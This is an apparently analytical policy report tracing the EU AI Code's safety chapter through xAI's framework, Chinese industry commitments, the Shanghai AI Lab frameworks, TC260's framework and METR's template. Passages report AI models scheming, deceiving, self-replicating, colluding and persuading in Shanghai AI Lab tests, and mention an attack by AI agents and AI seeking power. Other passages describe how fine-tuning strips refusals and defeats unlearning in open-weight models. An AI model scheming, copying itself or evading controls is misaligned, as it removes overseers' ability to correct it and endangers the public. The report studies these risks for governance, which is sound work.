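xAI (2025) ended its safety framework of December 2025 with a statement about its training data, as a Californian law requires. The company lists broad categories, such as public internet data and data from users, and says it has the necessary rights to the data. A company that prefers to disclose so little would have an obvious reason to avoid detailed commitments on transparency and copyright, though xAI hasn't given this as its reason.

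### The framework xAI published after signing

xAI had a draft framework before the Code was final. In that draft, dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) said that it planned to publish an updated version within three months. The update took six months and came out on 20 August, less than three weeks after the company had said it would sign the chapter.

The August framework didn't mention the Code and fell well short of it.

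xAI (2025) set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's normal answers with those it gives under pressure to lie. Both limits apply to how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, but the safety chapter requires tiers to be based on what the model is capable of. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks and relied on training the model to refuse, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

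AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. That seems a fair criticism of using MASK as the only limit for loss of control, because a model could be honest in conversation and still be able to copy itself to another server.

xAI said it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its findings. It had evidently used outside testers for cyber offence, but it did not promise to do so for each new model.

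xAI said it designates "risk owners" to deal with identified risks, which corresponds to one of the chapter's four responsibilities. xAI's framework did not assign anyone to check the owners' work.

### The later versions

xAI's next revision followed California. The version of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with SB 53. In place of xAI's own figure of more than 100 deaths, it uses the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. xAI also cited American and international standards, but not the Code that it had signed five months earlier.

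The two numerical limits stayed the same. xAI added periodic audits of whether staff were following the framework, but gave the job to the risk owners. Under the chapter's model arrangement, people who don't own the risk do the auditing, so the new audits brought xAI little closer to that arrangement.

The Code's influence becomes clear in the version of 30 June 2026, where xAI (2026) credits the safety chapter in two footnotes as the source of its terminology and choice of risks. xAI writes in the main text that the four risk areas came from "early analysis", and explains in the footnote that this analysis followed the chapter. This version is the first to treat harmful manipulation as a separate risk area.

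The rest of the document also follows the chapter closely. xAI identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, in that order. The analysis has the chapter's five parts, from gathering information that doesn't depend on the model to monitoring after release. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and lighter tests at trigger points. It also adopts a Security Goal and includes state-sponsored attackers in it, which the chapter doesn't expressly require. xAI commits to proceeding with development, as well as release, only if the risks are acceptable.

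xAI's framework is stronger evidence of the Code's influence on a written policy than anything in the documents of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The timing fits, and xAI names its source. The framework also isn't limited to models sold in Europe, so the same text covers American and European users of Grok, xAI's main model.

xAI adopted less of the chapter's substance. It says that it will "review the risk tiers" for each category but doesn't define any, and it has dropped the two numerical limits. It mentions tests by human experts but doesn't promise that they will be independent of the company. The risk owners keep much the same duties. None of the four distinctive measures appears. The version that the AI Office receives may contain tiers, but xAI's public framework now has fewer measurable limits than Meta's, even though xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta refused.

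| Part of the chapter | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The four specified risks | Covers cyber, chemical and biological risks and loss of control; still studying radiological and nuclear risks; omits manipulation | Covers all four |
| Measurable tiers | Several numerical thresholds | Mentions tiers without defining them |
| External evaluators | "Where appropriate" | No commitment |
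| Forecast of the next tier | None | None |
| Four separate responsibilities | Partly, without internal audit | Risk owners only |
| Unredacted access for a regulator | No; summaries of internal risks "as appropriate" | No; incident reports where the law requires them |
| Limit on holding back evaluators' findings | None | None |

The clearest difference between the signatories and Meta is in the first row. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all added manipulation to a public framework after the Code appeared, and Meta did not. Meta's criteria may explain this, since they cover only harms that are immediate or irreversible, and manipulation can work gradually. But Meta used the same criteria in 2025, and they didn't prevent it from adding loss of control.

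The timing suggests that signing had little immediate effect. xAI brought its public framework into line with the chapter 11 months after signing, about a month before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI had published its own compliance document a month before xAI's update. Approaching enforcement explains these dates better than the 2025 signatures do.

### Which part companies accept most easily

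xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter is the easiest part of the Code for a developer to accept. Meta's conduct points the same way, since it adopted procedures similar to the chapter's while remaining outside the Code. Neither company objects to voluntary safety promises as such: both made the Seoul commitments, and both signed the White House accord of September 2026.

The chapter may also have appealed to developers because they already had safety frameworks and it lets them set their own risk tiers. xAI signed it in the summer of 2025 and three weeks later published a framework that met few of its requirements. By contrast, a company can't satisfy copyright rules just by writing a policy, because those rules affect which data it may use for training.

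From the safety chapter, xAI adopted the list of risks, the sequence of steps and the vocabulary, while Meta adopted the review process. Both left out guaranteed external testing, a full separation of responsibilities and routine access for a regulator, which would give people outside the company, or independent staff within it, some power over its decisions. OpenAI's public framework has similar gaps.

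It is harder to establish from two companies that developers prefer the safety chapter to the other two. Twenty-one signatories accepted all three chapters, and xAI is the only company on the Commission's list that signed just one. Meta's Kaplan didn't say which chapter he objected to most. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, but chose not to. Either it objected to that chapter too, or it saw too little benefit in a partial signature.

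## China's safety commitments of December 2024

None of the major Chinese developers has signed the Code. But in December 2024, while the chairs were still drafting it, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the Chinese commitments), six promises on matters that the safety chapter also covers, such as testing models before release and putting someone in charge of safety. The Seoul commitments explain the resemblance between the two documents better than European influence does.

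### The signatories and their sponsors

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), available in an unofficial English translation in the AGORA database, lists the first signatories by their registered names. Four are large language model start-ups: DeepSeek (which the translation calls "DeepQuest"), Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Six are from the country's big technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others are the AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI arm. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, is not on the list.

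The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments. It worked through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by the ministry, with CAICT as its secretariat. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also the alliance's secretary-general.

The ministry's backing gives the promises more weight than their voluntary form suggests. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led working groups of the alliance that made recommendations and wrote an industry pledge. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that these recommendations became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat a voluntary commitment as an early version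 of a law. Signatories of the EU Code, by contrast, already have legal duties and use the Code to show that they meet them.

### The three texts compared

A month after the companies signed, Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments. He found similar promises, sometimes in identical language, but no comparable focus on red lines, the limits that a company promises not to cross. The table adds the safety chapter to the comparison. Roman numerals refer to the Chinese commitments.

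| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming before a release or update; tests of reliability in fields such as health care and law (II) | Tests for four specified risks, normally with external evaluators |
| Thresholds | Thresholds for intolerable risk; in the extreme, no development or deployment | "Realistic safety risk baselines" (I) | Measurable tiers; proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
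| Security | Less extensive on data and infrastructure | Protection of training data, business data, software and hardware (III, IV) | Protection of the model's parameters against stated types of attacker |
| Transparency | Openness with the public, within limits; more detail for trusted actors | Public information on safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks (V) | Full reports to the AI Office; public summaries only where necessary |
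| Governance | Roles, responsibilities and resources | A designated leader and specialised teams (I) | Four defined responsibilities |
| Open-source models | No separate promise | "Appropriate" safety measures (I) | Safeguards that still work on downloaded copies; no security duties once the parameters are public |

The Chinese signatories promise to set "realistic" baselines, but don't say how serious a risk a baseline should mark or what they will do if a model crosses it. The Chinese wording translated as "realistic" is closer to "suited to actual needs", which lets each company choose the level. Singer plausibly suggests that one possible reason for the omission is that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI. The omission doesn't help identify the Chinese text's source, because both the Seoul commitments and the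 safety chapter have thresholds that the Chinese drafters could have copied.

When testing large models, the companies promise to give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. These tests would show whether a hospital or bank could rely on a model, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Commitment VI comes closest to addressing loss of control. In it, the companies promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in AI that operates robots, but they don't make any release depend on the findings. They also don't promise to let outside evaluators test their models.

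**Security.** Both the Chinese commitments and the safety chapter call for encryption, but the Chinese companies promise to encrypt business data to keep trade secrets and users' files private, while the safety chapter requires companies to protect the model's parameters from theft. The Chinese commitments do not mention protecting parameters. Several leading Chinese developers publish their parameters for anyone to download, so theft is a smaller worry for them. The Chinese companies also promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data, and to test their infrastructure regularly with simulated attacks.

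On transparency, the Chinese text is much closer to the Seoul commitments than to the safety chapter. Its signatories promise to tell the public what a model can do, which fields it suits and where its limits lie, for example in model documentation or service agreements. Under the safety chapter, companies send most information to a regulator. The Chinese commitments name no regulator and set no deadline for reporting an incident, though they require companies to have an emergency procedure for their infrastructure.

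Under the commitments, a company must designate a leader responsible for safety and have specialised teams assess risks. Unlike the chapter, the commitments do not separate responsibility for owning a risk, monitoring it and auditing the work.

Singer lists the line on open-source projects among the differences from Seoul, and notes that Chinese companies are especially competitive in open source. The line commits them to very little, because it doesn't define "appropriate". CAICT returned to the subject in July 2025 with an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models. Its partners included a United Nations agency, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025).

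### Seoul or the Code's first draft

The final Code came out more than six months after the Chinese companies signed, so it can't have influenced the original commitments. The first draft, which the chairs published on 14 November 2024, is harder to rule out as an influence. AGORA dates the Chinese commitments to 1 December, while *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety policy, says the companies endorsed them on 24 December. CAICT would therefore have had between two and a half and six weeks to read the European draft, adapt it and get 17 companies to agree. The second draft appeared only five days before the later date.

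By December 2024, the Seoul commitments had been public for seven months. Zhipu AI had signed them, and their creators had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, so people in the Chinese industry had good reason to know the text.

Singer concluded from the shared wording that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese commitments. The wording is weaker evidence than he suggests, partly because he was writing in English about a document originally written in Chinese, and a translator who knew the Seoul text could have made the two sound more alike. He also didn't consider the European draft as a possible source.

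Singer points out that companies in both texts promise to use advanced AI to help solve the world's problems. This promise has little to do with managing risk, and the safety chapter doesn't include it. A drafter who started from a European text about systemic risk would have had no obvious reason to add it.

CAICT's later documents also suggest that the Code had little influence on it. In early 2025, CAICT invited signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Concordia AI reported. Two drafts of the Code were available by then. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on governing AI safety, discusses the Seoul commitments alongside CAICT's own as examples of industry practice. It gives the Code one sentence, in a separate section on how various governments, including China's,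 regulate AI. When the report advises companies to decide how much risk from advanced models they will accept, it again uses OpenAI's framework as its example, but it wrongly includes persuasion among the risks covered by the second version, from which OpenAI had dropped it.

The Chinese commitments were probably based on the Seoul commitments, but this evidence does not prove it. The Chinese text cites no source, and both texts could have drawn on older company policies.

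Evidence about how the commitments were drafted could still change the conclusion. The strongest evidence for European influence would be a statement from someone at CAICT that the drafters had worked from the European text, or a passage found in both the first draft of the Code and the Chinese commitments but not in the Seoul text or earlier company frameworks. It would also matter if CAICT had been one of the foreign public bodies that the AI Office admitted as observers. A Chinese draft from before 14 November with the same six promises would rule out European influence.

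### The restatement of July 2025

CAICT had a second opportunity to borrow from the Code when it presented a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, 16 days after the Code's final version appeared. It released the text in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the Code's group on technical safeguards, took part in the session where CAICT released the text.

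The revision shows little sign of the Code's influence. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the full text in Chinese and English, has seven commitments. The first five have only small changes in wording. The seventh is new and concerns international cooperation, public education and skills training. None of the seven contains risk tiers, a duty to use external evaluators or a list of the Code's four specified risks.

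The sixth commitment now includes preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which the text doesn't define. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that at the same session Yu Xiaohui warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT was clearly aware of these risks but did not name them in the commitments. The revision also removed references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The Chinese text therefore moved further from the safety chapter on loss of control, one of the chapter's four specified risks, just after the chapter became final.

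Sixteen days is a short time to revise an agreed text, but CAICT could have used the third draft of the Code, which had been public since March.

### Did DeepSeek withdraw?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". Readers could infer that DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, had abandoned its promises after seven months.

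People who dispute this reading say the second round was a plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. They add that DeepSeek was one of the companies that had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The documents mostly support the objection. The July text presents the members of CnAISDA as its initiators, and the network's founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated research institutes. CAICT's announcement doesn't list companies that accepted the new version, and AI Frontiers doesn't identify the list that omitted DeepSeek. Concordia AI found that a website launched by CAICT and the alliance showed five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joining the original 17. CAICT still counted 22 in January 2026, the number expected if none had left.

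The July text consists of commitments and repeats most of the earlier ones, so the objection goes too far in calling it a work plan. CAICT's report gives the number of companies that made disclosures but does not name them, so it is also unclear whether DeepSeek was among them. DeepSeek probably remained a signatory of the December text, but there is no evidence showing whether it accepted the July additions.

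### What the companies have done

CAICT began checking on the commitments soon after the companies signed. It asked them for details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. In July, 18 companies disclosed their practices, and CAICT published 43 examples covering team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia AI considered the examples "relatively generic" and found little detail about individual companies.

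CAICT's report of January 2026 is somewhat more specific. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI safety risks, Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and iFlytek audits its code and tests its systems for ways to break in. A Tencent security laboratory has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses. These measures match the commitments on governance and infrastructure. But CAICT has an interest in showing that its initiative works, and it thanks China Mobile, Tencent and Alibaba for helping with the report.

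Nobody appears to have verified the disclosures systematically. CAICT describes testing as a way to ensure that they are true, but as something for the industry to pursue in future. The alliance runs a safety benchmark of over a million test items, which CAICT says it developed with more than 30 organisations. In the same report, however, CAICT complains that the industry has no authoritative common system for testing safety, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started to build their own benchmark to deal with concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

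Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to judge, because each company had to publish a safety framework. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had no public framework in the Future of Life Institute's November comparison, so it had broken its promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had promised only to disclose their safety measures, which a few paragraphs on CAICT's website might satisfy.

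Some signatories took further steps in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported the staged release of the GLM-5.3 model in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. Either could count as carrying out the commitments, but companies also have commercial and regulatory reasons for such steps.

On 4 November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched another pledge, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including stronger security and better internal oversight, but also common technical standards and faster use of agents in manufacturing. The list has no risk thresholds or role for outside evaluators.

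## Chinese frameworks published after the Code

The Chinese commitments of December 2024 don't specify how much risk should stop a release, but other Chinese documents do. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework) in July 2025, the same month as the Code. They published version 2.0 a year later. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai added a companion framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

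These documents resemble the safety chapter much more closely than the commitments do, and the companion mentions the Code by name. Shanghai AI Lab was also one of the organisations that presented the revised commitments with CAICT in July 2025, so at least one presenter knew how to write the risk thresholds that the commitments lack.

### How the Shanghai framework works

The companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), takes its six stages from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Version 2.0 covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" covers everything the safety chapter deals with, but in the Shanghai framework it is only one category, which includes AI agents colluding with each other.

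The thresholds are of two kinds. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close to one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies version 1.0 to existing models, explains that three factors determine where the lines go:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and under what restrictions;
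- the threat source, meaning the person, fault or accident that could set off the harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

A model that can find the mistake in a failed biology experiment could help an untrained attacker past a step that normally takes years of practice, but only if the attacker can use the model without anyone noticing or refusing. The same model is less dangerous inside a hospital laboratory than on a public website.

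After testing, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If the model is in the red zone, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The main difference from the safety chapter is that the Shanghai framework specifies red lines for each area of risk, while signatories of the Code define their own tiers. This gives every developer that follows the framework the same starting point. But the framework is voluntary, and no regulator receives a report when a developer decides that its model is still in the yellow zone.

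### Where the method came from

Shanghai AI Lab ended the evaluation period for its 2025 report on 10 July, the day the Commission published the final Code. The final text therefore can't have shaped those tests, though the three earlier drafts could have.

The yellow line has an acknowledged American source, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Towards AI-45° Law*, the December 2024 paper that Shanghai AI Lab names as its guide, proposed early-warning thresholds to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing and models above it would need more rigorous checks, which is roughly how Anthropic's policy already worked.

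The six stages are older still. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that risk management standards differ in detail but share several core stages, and illustrates them with a process adapted from ISO 31000, an international standard that applies to any organisation. SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) in February, a month before the Code's third draft, under almost the same title as the Shanghai framework. It compares its four components with steps that the risk management scholars Raz and Hillson described in 2005.

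| Shanghai framework | Safety chapter | SaferAI, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Identify the risks (Commitment 2) | Identification |
| Thresholds | Define risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Analysis and evaluation |
| Analysis | Test the model and estimate the risk (3) | Analysis and evaluation |
| Evaluation | Decide whether the risk is acceptable (4) | Analysis and evaluation |
| Mitigation | Safety and security mitigations (5, 6) | Treatment |
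| Governance | Responsibility for risk (8) | Governance |

The stages would probably come in much the same order even if the EU had never written a Code. A citation of the Code for a particular rule would be better evidence of borrowing than the order of the stages.

The list of risks gives a slightly stronger hint of European influence. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical threats, "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation", and loss of control. These match the chapter's four specified risks, except that nuclear and radiological harm is missing, and in July 2025 no company's policy fully covered all four. "Harmful manipulation" was also one of the risks in the Code's third draft. METR offered a simplified Chinese template based on that draft, so Chinese readers had easy access to the list. But Shanghai AI Lab could have found all of these risks in American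 work. OpenAI had tracked persuasion until April 2025, and the lab cites OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and METR when it introduces the subject.

Ideas also spread through people who work with both Chinese and European organisations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led international organisation, recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Its contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who predicted in 2025 that the Code would have influence abroad. A Chinese company could learn about thresholds from such a group without reading the Code.

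### What the 2025 evaluation found

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, in seven risk areas. In one cyber test, a model had to complete every step on its own, from analysing a weakness to writing a program that exploited it. In the self-replication test, an agent had to install a complete working copy of itself on another machine without supervision.

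| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence; uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but the lab found that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. It didn't assign a zone for collusion because that risk depends on more than what a single model can do.

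The persuasion result shows that the zones have little effect when an outsider applies them. The yellow zone calls for controlled deployment, but most of these models were already open to the public, and Shanghai AI Lab could not restrict OpenAI's or Alibaba's models. Under the safety chapter, the company that assesses the risk can also act on the result.

These findings are now old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the evaluation for five areas of risk in February 2026. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

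### Why the chapter fits open-weight models poorly

Many of the chapter's safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. If Larkfield, the invented company in the earlier example, had published its model's parameters, it could not have limited the model's cyber capabilities to vetted firms.

Tse and colleagues describe other kinds of control a developer loses by publishing a model. The developer can't see how people use the copies, so it can't monitor them for misuse or trace an attack to a particular user. It can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. It also can't recall the copies, so the chapter's instruction to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks have become unacceptable has little effect after publication.

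Attackers can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself can write. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but researchers have defeated leading versions of it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even users with no bad intentions can weaken the safeguards by adapting a model to their own work.

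The Code accounts for part of this by requiring safeguards that suit the way a company releases its model. But the chapter doesn't identify a safeguard that keeps working on downloaded copies, and Tse and colleagues write that current ones typically fail. A developer whose model has reached a dangerous tier may therefore be able to comply with the chapter only by withholding the parameters. This matters most to the Chinese developers that release their best models openly.

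### What the companion framework proposes instead

The companion framework moves most of the work to before release. It keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but recommends that developers of open-weight models treat them as crossed at a lower capability level.

One reason is that publication gives the model to every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, whose money and expertise are comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user may not know how to remove a safeguard, but a professional team can remove it and publish the altered model, which the ordinary user can then download.

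The developer should therefore test not just the version it plans to publish but the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make, by retraining the model for biological or cyber misuse, editing its parameters and trying to remove its refusals. It should also compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere, because a model that adds nothing to existing tools adds little risk. The safety chapter similarly exempts a model from security duties if a more capable one is already available for download. The exemption doesn't include Tse and colleagues' caution that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each looks harmless compared with the last.

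They also consider how well society can defend itself. A model that helps attackers find software flaws is less dangerous where defenders can fix those flaws quickly, and open-weight models can help defenders do so. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But Tse and colleagues accept that this benefit depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers.

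The three zones now determine how a developer releases a model:

- **Green.** The developer publishes the parameters. The risk must be broadly acceptable even for versions that other people have altered to remove the safeguards.
- **Yellow.** The developer releases the model in stages or to vetted users, or offers it only through its own servers while it considers publication.
- **Red.** The developer suspends or postpones the release. If a published model turns out to belong here, only measures by others, such as the platforms that host it, can still help.

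The framework's preferred safeguard is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Studies have found that filtering withstands retraining better than safeguards added afterwards. It doesn't help if the attacker supplies the missing information, for example by giving the model access to a search tool. Once a model is published, some responsibility shifts to hosting platforms, which can check who downloads it and watch for misuse. The safety chapter places no comparable duties on platforms because it applies to the companies that provide the models.

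The framework's example of staged release is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai said people could use the model for harm as well as for legitimate work, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, which lets other software use the model on Z.ai's servers. It planned to publish the parameters only after completing safety evaluations and release preparations. Before publishing them, Z.ai could still cut off access or change the safeguards.

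The example shows an order of steps but not a threshold. Tse and colleagues rely on Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, and they don't name the security partners, assign GLM-5.3 to a zone or say what result would have kept the parameters private. The chapter also lists staged access for vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, but for this practice Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai itself, the UK AI Security Institute and Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer.

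Z.ai's promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework is overdue. The companion framework doesn't quite fulfil it, because it recommends practices to developers in general without committing Z.ai to follow them.

### How accurately the companion framework cites the Code

Tse and colleagues mention the Code twice, both times under internal governance, and both citations are inaccurate.

They first write that the Code requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. These duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, not the Code, and apply to both open and closed models. The list includes nothing specific to the safety chapter, such as risk tiers or external evaluators.

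The second citation concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Tse and colleagues write that such a company becomes the provider once its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule appears to come from the Commission's separate guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The chapter's ten commitments set out what a provider has to do but don't define who counts as a provider.

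Their references help to explain the mistakes. They cite the Future of Life Institute's summary of the AI Act, which they date to February 2024, for the first claim, and the institute's introduction to the Code, which they date to July 2024, for the second. Both dates are from before drafting of the Code began. The institute may have updated the pages since, but their 81-entry bibliography doesn't include the Code itself.

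Tse and colleagues most likely worked from summaries of European law. If they had used the chapter, they could have cited its rule on safeguards for openly released models, which bears directly on their subject. But they may have read the chapter and carelessly mislabelled it, since they also attribute a recommendation to version 2.0 of China's official governance framework while citing version 3.0.

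In either case, the framework doesn't depend on the Code. Tse and colleagues could delete both sentences without changing a stage, threshold or safeguard, and the framework includes none of the chapter's four distinctive measures. They credit version 2.0 for the structure and the lines, and an international standard, IEC/ISO 31010, for the approach to identifying risks. In the mitigation section, they cite the UK AI Security Institute's advice on open-weight models eight times. They even cite Meta, a non-signatory, which admits in its safety framework that such models are difficult to monitor.

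The two citations show that the Code has a reputation in China. Tse and colleagues chose it as their first example of rules for a developer's internal governance, although they didn't know it well enough to describe it correctly.

### China's official governance framework

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

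Version 3.0 of the framework keeps the basic structure of version 1.0, which classifies risks, matches them with technical responses and adds broader governance measures. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), two months before the Code's first draft. Xinhua presents the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal from October 2023.

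One later addition to the Chinese framework could in principle have come from Europe. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks in September 2025, two months after the Code required signatories to define risk tiers. But the Chinese framework now has a common scale, which the Code's safety chapter lacks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes five grades in version 3.0, which each industry is meant to develop into detailed rules.

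Loss of control is a closer match. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted growing concern about it in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models. Version 3.0, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), includes preventing loss of control in one of its five main principles, and its preface warns that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the Chinese framework also recognises that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The Code's safety chapter mentions self-replication too, but Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which ended on the day the Code came out, also covered it.

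Other parts of version 3.0 have little in common with the chapter. According to OhmyNews, it treats foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI, and it lists threats to the state's ideological security. An appendix on agents would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person would approve high-risk actions, and the operator would revoke an agent's credentials when retiring it. The chapter regulates how developers handle a model and has no such scheme for managing individual agents.

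Neither the structure of version 3.0 nor its stated origins suggest that it was based on the Code, although TC260 could still have taken individual technical measures from the Code. The framework isn't binding, but The Standard reports that China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. China's approach also relies on security assessments and outside testing. Unlike Anthropic, the Chinese government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

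## A published template and later laws outside Europe

The clearest case of anyone outside Europe reusing the safety chapter's text is a sample company framework from METR, an American AI evaluator. METR updated the framework in August 2025 to match the final chapter and credits the source on the first page. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on advanced AI models, but these laws are based much more on each other than on the Code.

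### What METR kept from the chapter

Much of the template restates the chapter as a series of promises beginning with "we", with blanks for a company's own job titles, dates and figures. Its definitions of the four specified risks, its rules for "similarly safe or safer" models and its four deadlines for reporting serious incidents are all close to the chapter's.

The template also includes all four of the chapter's distinctive measures. For the forecast, METR provides a form in which the company enters the dates by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing its current highest tier, with its reasons and assumptions. METR keeps the chapter's terms for the other three: the four responsibilities, the AI Office's unredacted access, and the limit on holding back evaluators' findings.

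METR names no developer that has used its template, and the template's licence doesn't require users to credit METR. The public frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and xAI lack both the dated forecast and the promise to evaluators, so none of these companies copied the whole template. Any of them could still have taken a paragraph from it, but the template follows the chapter so closely that a borrowed passage might look the same whether it came from the template or the chapter.

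### What METR added and left out

The chapter requires risk tiers without defining any. METR had to invent some, and it warns that the Code doesn't prescribe them and that the matching safeguards may be inadequate. Three of its tiers include figures:

- **Cyber offence.** The model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
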